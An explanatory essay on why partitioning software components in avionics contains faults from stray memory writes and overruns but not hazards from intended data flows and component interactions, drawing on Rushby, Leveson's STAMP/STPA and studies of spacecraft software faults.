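# Why isolating components does not contain hazards from their interactions and shared data

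## What isolation between components guarantees

Partitioning is a method of running several programs on one computer so that a fault in one cannot disturb the rest. Each program gets a partition, a share of the computer's memory, processor time and devices that software outside the partition cannot change or take away. The method matters most where a software fault can kill people, and much of its vocabulary comes from civil aviation.

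Engineers isolate software components largely to save money. Verifying software to the strictest standard is slow and expensive, and isolation lets them limit that work to a small assured core and develop the less assured components around it to a lower standard. This approach relies on a containment claim, which states that because a less assured component runs in isolation, its errors cannot cause a stated hazard. Testing such a claim requires first establishing what the isolation rules out.

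### Separate computers and shared ones

Historically, an airliner's autopilot, autothrottle (which sets engine thrust), flight management system and cockpit displays each had their own computer. Engineers call this a federated architecture. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rushby (1999) says its great merit is that a fault tends to stay where it starts, because the functions share so little. The functions do send each other data, but a designer can make each one check what it receives and cope with a bad source.

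Giving each function its own computer requires a lot of hardware. By Rushby's count, a large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors among its major functions, because each function needs redundant copies of its computer: typically four or more for primary flight control, three for the autopilot, and two for flight management. One function's spare cannot replace another's failed processor, so a single processor failure may ground the aircraft.

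Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on one computer system, with spare processors that can serve whichever function needs them. This saves weight, power and money, but it removes the physical separation between functions. A faulty function might then take processor time that other functions need, overwrite their memory or send commands to their actuators (the motors and valves that move things). The affected function can do almost nothing about this by itself, because its defences would run on the same corrupted machine. The shared computer therefore has to provide the protection that functions used to get from being in separate boxes.

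### Why sharing makes everything expensive

A hazard is a state of the aircraft that can end in an accident, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight. A thrust reverser directs engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft on the runway. For each function, safety engineers list the failure conditions, which are the effects on the aircraft and the people in it if the function stops or does the wrong thing. They assign each failure condition a severity class, and the worst class sets the function's development assurance level, a grade from A to E.

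| Level | Worst failure condition | What it means on board |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to work reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight rise in workload |
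| E | No safety effect | No effect on safety or on the crew's workload |

The level governs how much work goes into requirements, reviews and tests. It does not measure how often the software fails. Level A demands very thorough testing and independent checks of much of the work, while the industry's software guidelines, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, ask for almost nothing at Level E. (Aviation practice also allows lower levels where independent components would all have to fail together, a rule with difficulties of its own.)

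If a Level A autopilot and a Level E maintenance log share a processor without isolation, a stray write from the log can corrupt the autopilot's data. Because the log can then contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, it counts as Level A software, however trivial its purpose. Every program on the processor is likewise held to the level of the most critical one.

The same effect occurs within a single function. If all the software in an autopilot needs Level A assurance, its makers have a strong reason to leave out anything inessential. Rushby points out that what they leave out may include services that would make flying safer, such as continuous self-testing or advisory messages to the pilot.

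If partitioning prevents a fault in the log from reaching the autopilot, engineers can grade the log on its own effects. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998) describes a reference design with Level A, Level C and Level E partitions above one kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, which enforces the separation. Some of the work then moves to the kernel and the platform, which developers must qualify at or above the level of the most critical application on board. Partitioning is therefore worthwhile when the kernel is small and allows a large amount of code to drop a level or two.

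Rushby argues that even serious flight functions need partitioning. Aircraft certification relies on failures being independent wherever their combination could be catastrophic. A design fault in the autothrottle is survivable on the assumption that the automatic landing function does not fail with it, and a fault that spreads from one to the other breaks that assumption. Nor can certification be relied on to remove all design faults. The effort it requires is proportional to the consequences of failure, so a program certified to a low level may well contain faults. Rushby would partition even programs of equal level, because it is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job.

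He also limits the purpose of partitioning to controlling the extra danger that comes from sharing, chiefly the spread of design and coding errors. Partitioning does not protect a function if its processor fails. Only replicating the function on other processors does, just as if it had a computer to itself.

### Separating memory and devices

Spatial partitioning means software in one partition cannot alter another partition's code or private data, in memory or in transit, and cannot command another partition's private devices. Systems usually enforce this with a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks or translates every memory address the processor uses.

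Suppose the maintenance log tries to write to an address that belongs to the autopilot. While ordinary programs run, the processor is in a restricted "user" mode, and the MMU checks each address against the running partition's table. The autopilot's address is not in the log's table, so the write fails. Only the kernel, which runs in a privileged mode, can edit the tables, and the tables also block ordinary programs from the kernel's own memory. The weak point is the switch between the two modes, because a program that gained privileged mode could rewrite the tables. Rushby notes that some processors have had design flaws that make this switch hard to protect.

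When one partition's turn ends, the kernel copies the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) into memory set aside for that partition. It then loads the next partition's saved registers and address table, so that partition's program resumes where it stopped. Alternatively, the system can give each partition a slot long enough to finish its work and start it from a known state each time, which avoids some of the copying.

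Most processors treat a device's controls as memory addresses, so the same tables can restrict access to them. But some devices move large blocks of data directly into memory without passing through the MMU, and a faulty program could instruct such a device to write into another partition. One fix Rushby mentions is to cut or hard-wire some of the device's address lines so that it cannot physically reach the wrong memory. Where several partitions must share a device that obeys commands, he would give it to a separate management partition that checks the commands. He cites the Clementine spacecraft, which was lost when a software fault sent garbage over a bus with no such check and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

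Rushby's example of a memory fault is Phobos 1, a Soviet probe sent towards Mars in 1988. He attributes its loss to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. If the keyboard software and the flight control had run in separate partitions, the overflow would have stopped at the boundary.

In Rushby's account, the loss of Phobos 1 illustrates what spatial partitioning stops, but in other accounts it does not. In The Schenectady Gazette's *Soviet Mistake Led to 'Suicide' for Mars Probe* (1988), Roald Sagdeev of the Soviet Institute of Space Research blamed one wrong letter in a long series of radio commands. According to jatan.space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*, a missing character put the craft into a test mode that switched off the thrusters it used to point itself at the Sun. If that is right, the fatal instruction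 arrived through the normal command channel, and memory protection would not have stopped it.

Engineers can also protect memory without an MMU. Software fault isolation inserts a check before any memory access whose target a tool cannot work out in advance, and Rushby cites a reported slowdown of only 4 per cent. A stray particle may still flip a bit in an address after the check has run, but Rushby judges the added risk too small to matter. Let $p$ be the chance that such an upset strikes any one function, and $q$ the chance that it then escapes into some other function. With $n$ other functions on the processor, escapes are $n$ times as likely, but each has only one chance in $n$ of hitting the function of interest. That function's total risk therefore rises from $p$ to $p + n \cdot pq/n = (1+q)p$, whatever the value of $n$. The hardware method may be more exposed to such upsets, because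 one flipped bit inside a large MMU can send a partition's writes systematically into its neighbour's memory.

### Separating time

A program that never touches another program's memory can still make that program fail by using up the processor. Flight control software has to produce correct results on time, and some of its tasks must run within a millisecond of their scheduled time. Temporal partitioning therefore means that software in one partition cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how promptly and regularly it gets that service.

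Partitions commonly run on a fixed timetable. The kernel gives each partition a set slot, say 20 milliseconds in every 100, and repeats the cycle. It sets a timer before handing over the processor. If the program is still running when its slot ends, because it is stuck in a loop or an input is taking longer to process than planned, the timer interrupts it and the kernel starts the next partition. Developers can order the tasks within their own partition's slot however they like, because a bad choice there takes no time from the other partitions.

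Taking the processor away from an overrunning program is sometimes not enough, because the program may hold a lock on a disk or sensor that the next partition needs. The kernel could break the lock, but the device may be halfway through an operation and unusable. This is another reason Rushby wants a management partition between shared devices and their users. The timer also depends on the kernel working correctly. On Magellan, a spacecraft sent to Venus, a kernel flaw left a program in a loop that only reset the watchdog timer meant to catch such loops, and other components had to reset the system to recover the craft.

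Kernel operations can also delay a partition. Blasum's *Partitioning in Safety and Security* bounds a partition's wait by adding the longest possible kernel operation to the fixed timetable, so someone must establish that longest time by analysis and measurement. This is harder on processors with several cores, because two partitions can run at the same time on different cores while sharing a cache (fast memory close to the processor) or a memory controller. Traffic from one then slows the other, even though both keep to their time slots.

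If the isolation mechanism is simple enough, much of what it guarantees can be proved mathematically. SRI International's *Formally Verified Hardware Encapsulation Mechanism for Security, Integrity, and Safety* (2002) records a machine-checked proof, made up of some 900 smaller proofs, that a small kernel and its supporting hardware keep partitions apart in both memory and time. The proof concerns a deliberately simple model. Compliance with a standard is much weaker evidence of isolation. ARINC 653 specifies the interface between avionics programs and a partitioning operating system, and Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, quotes the standard's warning that compliance must not be taken to assure robust partitioning.

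### The Gold Standard and its exemption

Rushby proposes a benchmark for partitioning that he calls the Gold Standard. The partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal federated system, in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals and every message between partitions travels on its own wire.

The imaginary machine is a useful mental picture, but a developer cannot test a program on it. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, suggested a version of the standard that refers only to the real machine, which Rushby calls the Alternative Gold Standard. It requires that what a program does, and how quickly, be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". If a system meets this standard, a program will run the same whether the other partitions are full or empty, so its developers can test and certify it on the actual computer before the other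 programs exist.

Most programs need input from their neighbours, so the "empty" partitions have to contain stubs that supply it. A program that takes its altitude from another partition is meant to be affected by that partition. The requirement that a program be unaffected by other partitions therefore needs an exception that allows intended communication but still forbids everything unintended. Rushby says that the Alternative Gold Standard needs further work before it can cover partitions that interact.

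That exemption is hard to write down exactly. Researchers in computer security already had a precise notion of one program not affecting another, called noninterference. Take a sequence of instructions $w$ in which programs $u$ and $v$ both take part. Let $P(w,u)$ be the same sequence with all of $u$'s instructions deleted, $S(w)$ the state of the machine after running $w$, and $O(s,v)$ the part of state $s$ that $v$ can view. If $v$ has no permission to see the outputs of $u$, noninterference requires

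$$O(S(w),v) = O(S(P(w,u)),v).$$

Noninterference requires that $v$'s results stay the same when all of $u$'s actions are deleted. For partitions that never communicate, this captures the Alternative Gold Standard well. Di Vito finds it too strong for avionics, where partitions send each other messages and also interact indirectly through shared sensors and displays. He considered writing exceptions into the formula but feared that they would allow too much. Rushby similarly objects that once $u$ may communicate with $v$, noninterference cannot distinguish the agreed message from tampering with $v$'s private data. Modeling the message buffer as a third party between them separates the two cases, but he finds this artificial.

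Di Vito's model requires that the shared computer produce only results that an equivalent federated system, made up of separate computers, could also have produced. The model covers memory but not timing.

The original Gold Standard needs no exemption for communication between components, because its ideal system already has wires between the computers. Anything that could travel over those wires therefore passes the test, including a wrong altitude.

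### What a perfect partition leaves open

According to *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001), when partitioning works, a faulty component cannot affect a healthy component's computations, its ability to communicate, or the services it provides and uses. The faulty component can then cause harm only by supplying faulty data or by performing its own function incorrectly.

The data route uses a path between components that the designers intend and the partition allows, here called a permitted channel. In an efficient design, the sender writes into a buffer that the receiver can read. The kernel controls which components may write to the buffer, but it does not ensure that the contents are correct. Rushby's 1999 report therefore requires developers to verify the receiving program assuming that the sender may put arbitrary data anywhere in the buffer whenever it has control. Even correct data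 can mislead if it is old. An altimeter reading from one second ago is much less useful during a landing than in cruise.

A hazard can also arise without any message between programs. Spatial partitioning prevents other programs from commanding the thrust reverser, but the reverser's own software must be able to command it. If that software opens the reverser in flight, it endangers the aircraft even though the partition has worked correctly.

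Rushby's slides *Partitioning and Protection* take two definitions from a paper by certification authorities. Component X is strictly protected from Y if nothing Y does has any effect on X's operation, and safely protected if nothing Y does has any effect on X's safety properties. An autopilot that accepts a target altitude from the flight management system cannot be strictly protected from it. Whether it is safely protected depends on how it responds when the target lies below the next ridge, which memory tables and schedules do not determine. A claim that a hazard is contained requires safe protection against that hazard, and partitioning provides only part of that protection when components communicate.

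The components themselves have to provide the safety that isolation does not guarantee. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby asks engineers to certify each component against assumptions about how its neighbours behave, both when they work and after they have failed. A thrust reverser may normally use data from the engine controller, but it must check that the data are sound and recent, and do something safe when they are not. It may still have to assume that the controller never completely loses control of the engine, in which case engineers must prove that about the controller. They must also show that when one component enters a degraded mode, it does not push its neighbour into a worse one and start a chain of failures through the system. Partitioning makes this reasoning possible because it limits the ways one program can harm another to a list short enough to examine. This is probably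 the best argument for partitioning apart from cost.

The list covers software, but the parts of an aircraft also affect each other physically. Rushby gives the example of Concorde. Normal design considered only that the tyres could affect the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through heat in the undercarriage bay, but it later turned out that a disintegrating tyre could also pierce a fuel tank in the wing.

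Control programs have a physical connection of this kind even when everything works. Thrust and pitch both change an aircraft's speed and its flight path, yet federated designs gave thrust to the autothrottle and pitch to the autopilot, on separate computers. According to A. A. Lambregts, a flight control specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration quoted in the 1999 report, each system constantly upset the other, badly enough in turbulence to make the ride unacceptable, and the remedy on older Boeing 747s was to switch the autopilot to another mode. Rushby uses the case to argue for integration, since functions that share a computer are easier to coordinate. The case also fits the view of some safety engineers that hazards often arise between components that each work as designed. The two computers had separate processors and memory, much as the Gold Standard requires, but they interfered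 with each other through the motion of the aircraft. A perfect partition between them on one machine would not have reduced that interference.

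## The argument that hazards arise between components

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers cannot make a system safe just by making its parts reliable. Applied to isolation, her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system, and no component has it alone.
2. Software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident.
3. Studying components one at a time gives the right answer about the whole only if their interactions are simple and known.
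4. In complex systems the interactions are often neither, so isolating the components and checking each one cannot by itself establish that the system is safe.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The evidence about software comes from accident reports. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) cites the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed while descending to Mars. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. Such noise was normal, but the software engineers had instructions to treat those signals as a sign of landing, so the software shut down the descent engines too early.

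The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which the components behave as specified and the loss comes from what they do together. In a component failure accident, at least one component stops doing its specified job.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an older case from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer at an English plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the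 water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

Running the gearbox monitor and the water control in separate partitions would not have helped, because the warning would still have arrived through a permitted channel and the water control would still have applied its rule.

Whether "nothing failed" in these cases depends on the definition of failure. Leveson counts a component as failed only when it does not meet its specified requirements, so a component with bad requirements can do harm without failing. One could equally say that such a component has failed because it does not do what people needed. Isolation does not contain the hazard under either definition, because software in a partition will still carry out a bad requirement.

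### What separate analysis assumes

Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system by contrasting it with reliability. An engineer can study a valve by itself and estimate how likely it is to work as specified, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Similarly, she notes that a gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it in the mall is far less safe. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that exists only at the level of the whole, like the shape of an apple, which makes no sense as a description of its cells.

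Engineers usually deal with complexity by taking a system apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. Leveson points out that this assumes each piece behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops tie its behaviour to the others, and the interactions are simple enough to study separately from the pieces. These assumptions hold well in structural mechanics. Other systems, such as a gas, have so many interchangeable parts that statistics can describe them. Leveson places software-intensive systems between these extremes, because their parts interact too much to be studied separately and the systems have too much structure for statistical averages to describe them.

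The sociologist Charles Perrow named two features that make systems dangerous. Interactive complexity means components can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily understand. Tight coupling means a disturbance in one part quickly spreads to others. Leveson credits Perrow with the term "system accident" for losses that arise from interactions. In *Composing Safe Systems* (2011), Rushby writes that Perrow regards unintended interactions and these two features as the primary causes of disasters in every field of engineering. Rushby adds that computer systems generally have more of both features than other machines do, even in normal operation.

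Partitioning reduces both to some extent, but only where programs share a computer's memory and processor time, and it does not remove the links that designers create on purpose.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's own accident model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models commonly describe an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to another, which encourages engineers to strengthen the parts or put barriers between the events. In STAMP, by contrast, accidents happen when the system's controls do not enforce constraints, which are conditions the system must always satisfy, such as keeping a reactor below a maximum pressure.

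A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a process model, its picture of the process's state. In software, this model may be just a few variables. The controller chooses commands based on the model, so if the model is wrong, even a sound algorithm can issue a disastrous command. In Mars Polar Lander's software, the process model wrongly showed the craft as already on the ground.

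Controllers also form a hierarchy. Software may control a valve while an operator supervises the software, managers set the operator's procedures, and a regulator oversees the company. STAMP also treats a bad procedure or a lax inspection as a control problem, in which managers or regulators lack feedback and hold mistaken beliefs.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in April 2026 for the process industry, is the latest statement of the model. Component failures still matter in the model, but Leveson now defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by how probable and severe those failures are.

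Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit. To keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, an automatic protection system closed the route to it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

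The protection system worked as intended, and a designer who examined it in isolation might have found nothing wrong with it. But it enforced one constraint, that no liquid should enter the flare, in a way that violated another, that gas must be able to escape.

Leveson then traces the causes upwards. The plant's control system gave operators almost no help during a restart, the operators had written their own restart instructions without the necessary experience, and government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents. Much of this comes from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, which Leveson praises for going well beyond a list of failures. The case therefore shows that STAMP can organise the facts of an accident, but it is weaker evidence that STAMP uncovers facts other investigators would miss.

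### Shared data in integrated avionics

In 2014, Leveson and her MIT colleague Cody Fleming applied the argument to partitioned aircraft computers in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*. They start from a commercial attraction of these systems, which is that separate companies can write applications independently and an integrator can combine them later. Developers define the data that pass between the partitioned applications in interface control documents.

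According to Fleming and Leveson, this practice assumes that partitions and interface documents together isolate the aircraft's functions, and that the documents give engineers a thorough understanding of any interactions that remain. They argue that both assumptions can fail, particularly where applications depend heavily on each other's data or influence each other's execution.

One cited example is a Boeing 747 incident that the South African Civil Aviation Authority investigated. As the aircraft raised its nose to take off, some of the flaps on the front edges of its wings, which help produce lift at low speed, retracted without any command from the crew and stayed in for about 23 seconds. The pilots received stall warnings but did not know that the flaps had moved. They kept the aircraft flying until the flaps came out again.

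The retraction was a deliberate feature. Exhaust from an open thrust reverser strikes these flaps and shortens their life, so the flap logic retracted them whenever it received "reverser unlocked" signals from both inboard or both outboard engines. During this takeoff, it received false signals from the inboard engines, 2 and 3. Nobody had identified the possibility of such false signals when the manufacturer amended the logic.

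Two signals were false, so this is not a pure component interaction accident. It is still a good test of partitioning, because the flap logic did the wrong thing by acting on bad data from a permitted channel, without any corrupted memory or lost processor time.

Fleming and Leveson accept that such interactions also happened on older aircraft, but they expect more of them. When functions had separate computers, the difficulty of wiring them together limited how many connections designers made. A shared platform removes that limit. They suggest that the number of potential interactions could increase by orders of magnitude, though this is a forecast.

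Another of their examples, taken from the certification specialists Bartley and Lingberg, requires no fault. A flap controller sends other programs the value "flaps extended", which could mean that the flaps have reached their first extended position, or only that they have left the fully retracted one. It could also refer to the pilot's flap lever, again with either meaning. The differences matter because flaps may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach position, and after a hydraulic failure the lever can move while the flaps stay still.

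Suppose the flap engineers solve a problem of their own by calculating the value from the lever instead of the flaps. Every program that uses the value now receives different information, but the message format and the interface document stay the same, so developers may conclude that no other program needs rechecking. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the experts on the receiving systems have to assess such a change.

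Fleming and Leveson's procedure for catching these problems begins with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding commands that are unsafe in a particular context, such as turning on reverse thrust while a flap is in the path of the exhaust. Analysts then list every piece of information about the aircraft's state that several controllers use, and compare how each controller interprets it. The thrust reverser controller must treat a flap as extended as soon as it leaves its retracted position. The cockpit display should show "extended" only when the flap has reached its extended position, or the crew may think too early that their job is done. No single definition of "extended" is safe for both, even though the reverser controller and the display exchange no data and so look independent.

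Next, the analysts look for design changes that would remove the conflict. They check which assumptions of the original hazard analysis each change affects, so they don't have to repeat the rest of the analysis. Defining "extended" as "in position" solves the problem for the crew but not for the reverser. Fleming and Leveson conclude that the system needs more variables to describe the flaps, and perhaps new logic in the programs that read those variables.

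This demonstration covers only three functions, and the authors worked through it by hand, which they admit could be a serious limitation for larger systems. They started from an ambiguity that Bartley and Lingberg had already described, so the example explains the procedure well but does not test whether analysts would find a previously unknown conflict.

### Where Rushby agrees and where he differs

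Rushby describes much the same limit to partitioning as Leveson does. *Composing Safe Systems* divides unexpected interactions into two classes. Some use a pathway nobody anticipated, such as a stray write into another program's memory. Others are unexpected behaviour along a known pathway, such as the false reverser signals on the 747. Partitioning blocks the unexpected pathways but leaves the known ones open.

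Rushby writes that partitioning by itself can guarantee only properties that amount to an absence of information flow. In one of his examples, secret data in a computer system may reach an unclassified network only through a "sanitizer", a program that removes whatever must stay secret. Partitioning can ensure that nothing bypasses the sanitizer, but not that the sanitizer removes everything it should. Most kinds of safety are even harder to guarantee because, as Rushby and Leveson both say, they emerge from the interactions of many components. Rushby adds that this is why the Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft and engines, not their components.

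Rushby and Leveson differ on the remedy. Rushby keeps partitioning as the first step, after which engineers can add monitors that block bad behaviour on the permitted channels. But monitors may do no more than turn a malfunction into a loss of function, so he also wants engineers to prove that the intended interactions are correct. He prefers to do this with assume/guarantee reasoning, in which each component's proof relies on stated assumptions about the others.

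Automated tools can help find those assumptions. Rushby applied one to a pair of processors that check each other's results. He already knew that the pair could deliver a wrong answer if both processors made the same mistake, and the tool led him to three more scenarios. Even so, he called it "generally infeasible at present" to guarantee safety from proofs about components, and offered his methods as a research agenda.

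In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby traces the new difficulties of certification chiefly to greater interaction and integration. Fleming and Leveson find in an earlier version of the paper a framework that requires engineers to be able to derive the system's properties solely from those of its components. They object that this may violate the principle of emergence.

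The University of York's *Controlling interactions between components*, a page of safety assurance guidance, states that components can meet their individual requirements and still behave unsafely together. It says developers should identify and manage such interactions, but its entry on how to demonstrate this reads "To be determined".

### How much "emergent" explains

Fleming and Leveson's objection depends on what "emergent" means. An emergent property could be one that depends on the parts and how they fit together, so nobody can find it by inspecting a single part. It could also be one that nobody could derive even from complete knowledge of the parts and their connections. Only this stronger meaning would rule out Rushby's approach.

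Leveson calls emergent properties irreducible, but she also grants that an apple's shape is eventually explainable in terms of its cells. The accidents she describes support the second, weaker view. Anyone who knew the rule about leaving the controls alone, the timing of the catalyst and the rate of cooling could have worked out that the English reactor might overheat, but the engineers did not put those facts together.

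The term "emergent" therefore explains little, because it means that inspecting parts is not enough without identifying which combination is dangerous. The rest of STAMP explains more about an accident, because engineers can use it to identify which constraint was not enforced, what feedback was missing and which controller had an incorrect model of the process.

Rushby's approach has its own weakness, because a proof covers only what its model includes. If engineers model "flaps extended" as a true-or-false message and leave out the physical flap, they can prove that the programs exchange the message correctly even though the reverser still blasts a half-extended flap. STPA also takes systems apart. Fleming and Leveson admit that examining control loops one at a time makes the coupling between them hard to see, so they added a step that compares shared variables.

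The argument refutes the inference from "this component cannot corrupt the others" to "this component cannot contribute to the hazard". It does not show that isolation fails. None of these accidents required a partition to let through a stray write or lose control of the processor, and Fleming and Leveson call partitioning "clearly valuable and necessary". The inference may still be sound for a maintenance log that sends nothing to the flight controls and has no physical effect on the aircraft. It becomes less reliable as the assured core depends more on information from a less assured component.

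### Criticism of STAMP

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, finds nothing wrong with STAMP but disputes how new it is. He considers it very similar to the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason, which pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese and an accident as a path through holes in all of them. Leveson had described Reason's model as a reinvention of an old theory in which causes topple like dominoes. Hopkins replies that one falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next, whereas a hole in one defence is necessary for the accident but does not make the next defence fail. Leveson had also accused the model of neglecting organisational decisions, but Hopkins says Reason traces the holes to such decisions, sometimes made years earlier.

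Hopkins makes a good case that Leveson was unfair to Reason. Leveson's point about isolation still holds, since it does not depend on who thought of it first. Reason's Swiss cheese model also fits the Moerdijk accident a little awkwardly. Reason could count the plant's flawed design as a hole, but the barrier that trapped the gas worked as designed.

A critic on a safety engineering mailing list raised a different objection, that STAMP gives the word "cause" a new meaning, and asked whether the model was right. Leveson (2013), in *Sorry about message just sent*, answered that she had only applied existing systems theory to accidents and that her model included the older ones as a subset. She said she did not know what it would mean for a model to be "right" and proposed judging it by its usefulness. She cited a trial by EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, in which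 experts applied several methods to a nuclear plant design without knowing that the plant had suffered a serious incident. By her account, only STPA found the scenario behind the incident. The details are proprietary, and some of what she reported came from a student participant.

The same critic described a STAMP analysis of a German train derailment that looked for feedback loops where the railway had a strict hierarchy. He thought the railway would have good reasons to refuse to add them. Leveson suspected that the analysts had misunderstood the method. In her 2026 paper, she similarly complains that published comparisons often use inexperienced STPA teams. She may be right in both cases, but if critics' poor results are counted as misuse, it becomes harder to show that the method isn't useful.

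In that paper Leveson concedes that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, which looks for deviations from intended operation. The best one she knows of, by Jamal and colleagues (2022), studied a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut a gas valve in certain conditions, and the omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire identified its causes with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time. This is encouraging for STPA, but because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident, their comparison could not have revealed an accident that HAZOP would prevent and STPA would miss.

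## Where faults in safety-related software have been found

Accidents such as the loss of Mars Polar Lander show that software can meet its requirements and still destroy a spacecraft. Leveson chose these accidents to illustrate her argument, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. That requires collecting a large number of faults and sorting them by origin. Most of the people who have done this worked on spaceflight.

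The counts matter to claims about containment because a partition can stop a coding fault from spreading through memory but cannot correct a wrong requirement. If most dangerous faults begin as wrong requirements, isolation would seem to remove only a small part of the danger. Some of this inference holds up, but the evidence for it has gaps.

### Errors caught before launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

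For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake put the fault there, and what weakness in the development process made that mistake likely. The program faults fall into four groups. Behavioural faults, where the software performs a function but not as the requirements specify, made up 52 per cent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo. Operating faults are missing operations, often a check that input data are reasonable. Conditional faults are nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit, and 73 per cent of them were safety-related. Interface faults are incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

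Lutz found that behavioural, operating and conditional faults usually came from misunderstood requirements. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. Lutz also found that unidentified requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements.

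Lutz's answer to the first question is that about half of the errors were programs that did not do what the requirements asked. Taken alone, this suggests bad coding, but according to her second answer, the programmers had mostly coded what they thought the requirements meant. Anyone who cites Lutz for the view that dangerous faults come from requirements is relying on the second answer.

Lutz's finding about teams is a problem for partitioned systems, because different companies may develop different partitions. She advised dividing up responsibility for a system but not communication about it.

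The sample covers two spacecraft and leaves out any errors that programmers caught before integration and system testing.

### Anomalies in flight

*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examines 199 reports of critical anomalies that occurred after launch on seven spacecraft that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had launched or operated since 1989. Operators file such a report whenever a system does something they did not expect, so the sample includes near misses and misunderstandings as well as defects.

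Two analysts separately classified every report using a scheme adapted from IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification. It records when an anomaly surfaced, what condition triggered it, what the engineers changed in response, and what kind of change they made. The analysts then compared their answers and settled differences by discussion.

The most common trigger, at 35 per cent, was difficulty in accessing or delivering data. Lutz and Mikulski knew that such difficulties caused minor anomalies but had not expected them to cause critical ones. Another third of the reports had an unusual trigger: recovery from an earlier fault, a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument, or a hardware failure. Only 36 of the 199 anomalies happened during a critical phase such as launch or landing.

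Engineers changed a procedure or document in response to 61 of the anomalies, ground software in response to 45, and spacecraft software in response to 44. In roughly a third of those 44 cases, they added a requirement, either to handle a rare but serious event or to make up for failed or limited hardware.

These figures are a poor guide to what was originally at fault. Nobody can repair hardware on a distant spacecraft, so engineers often change the software instead, and a new procedure may be the quickest way to work around a software defect. Two of the seven spacecraft account for 120 of the reports. Some anomalies also had several triggers that were each harmless alone, so choosing one trigger per report can hide the combination that caused the anomaly.

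Lockheed Martin, which builds spacecraft, reviewed its own software problems expecting to find a handful of root causes, but found 130. According to an article published by NASA (2013), most came from an inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. Jolly (2013) is more cautious in his slides about the review, reporting that the team could not definitively link the large majority of the causes, although the problems all seemed to revolve around interfaces. The review is therefore better evidence of what experienced engineers believe than of how often each kind of fault occurs.

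### Sixty years of incidents

The study covering the longest period is *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, in which Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Thirty-one involved spacecraft, and six came from medicine or commerce. She included an incident if software behaved unexpectedly, the result was a loss or a close call, and different software might have changed the outcome. Two NASA teams searched for the incidents and helped classify them.

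| What Prokop asked about each incident | Number of incidents, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output or none? | Wrong output 47; none 8 |
| Could extra code have prevented the incident? | Yes 22 |
| Where did the error enter? | Code or logic 32; stored data 9; sensor input 8; commands 6 |
| Was it a traditional programming error? | Yes 10 |
| Was the cause something the project could not reasonably have known? | Yes 9 |
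| Would a reboot have cleared it? | Yes 4 |

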